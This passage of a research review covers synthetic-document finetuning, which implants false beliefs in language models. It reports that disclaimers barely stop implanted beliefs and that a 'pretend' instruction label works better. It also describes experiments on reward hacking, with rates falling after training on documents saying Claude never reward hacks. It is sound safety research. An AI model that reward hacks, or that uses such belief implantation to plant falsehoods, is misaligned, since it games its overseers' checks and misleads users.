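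Slocum and colleagues then put a disclaimer at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the story and pointed out which parts were untrue. Both disclaimers weakened Llama's belief in egregious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on its belief in more plausible claims, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson rejecting a move to the LIV tour in 2022.

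When the researchers asked Llama whether the documents were trustworthy, it cited the disclaimer and identified them as false. Training on the documents still made it treat their content as true. This is the clearest evidence that a model's ability to read a warning doesn't determine what it learns from the text below it.

However, a disclaimer is much weaker than a "not" inside the sentence. A baking document with a disclaimer still contains sentences like "Professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F", so training directly raises the probability of "450" after the affirmative wording, and no spillover is needed. To learn the right lesson, the model would have to make that change depend on a warning that may be hundreds of tokens earlier. In "Professional bakers do not bake cakes at 450°F", the negation is part of the claim, and the affirmative sentence never appears. So the failure of disclaimers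 doesn't show that ordinary denials fail too. That failure is closer to Enkhbayar's result, in which a model learned to write insecure code from examples with warnings around them.

Slocum and colleagues found one kind of label that did work. They trained the model on conversations about the false claims, each preceded by a statement that the claims were false and an instruction to pretend they were true. Without this label, the trained model no longer expressed the false beliefs. They suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers.

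Another possible reason is that the instruction included the whole false story. The model could then predict the conversations from the prompt, so it had little to store in its parameters. But the longer disclaimer also included a summary of the story and had little effect, so the instruction to pretend probably mattered too. The format also mattered, because the same approach worked less completely with documents than with conversations.

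The experiments also show that a model can become more likely to bring up a topic independently of whether it believes the claims about it. When training left out the ordinary web pages and another precaution, the models mentioned the implanted topic in answers to distantly related questions. When asked which false claim they had recently learned, some models named the implanted one. They named it about as often when asked for a true one, so the topic seems to have come up because it was prominent, not because of how the models judged it.

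### Documents about what an AI system does not do

Hu and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking is the test most relevant to text about AI systems. They trained a Haiku model, a smaller version of Claude, on documents based partly on the statement that Claude "will NEVER reward hack", and its rate of reward hacking fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. If the association argument held for behaviour, the rate should have risen, but the documents also included the affirmative statement that Claude puts the user's intent above all else, which could explain the fall. The reduction persisted through some kinds of later training but disappeared after fine-tuning on example conversations.

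A belief about AI behaviour may also change what a model says more than what it does. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model that reward hacking is compatible with being a well-behaved AI, in the hope that it could then learn to reward hack without starting to misbehave in other ways. The model expressed the belief much more often, even in debates, but the belief did not prevent the wider misbehaviour. Prompts that presented reward hacking as acceptable while the model was learning to do it largely prevented that misbehaviour.
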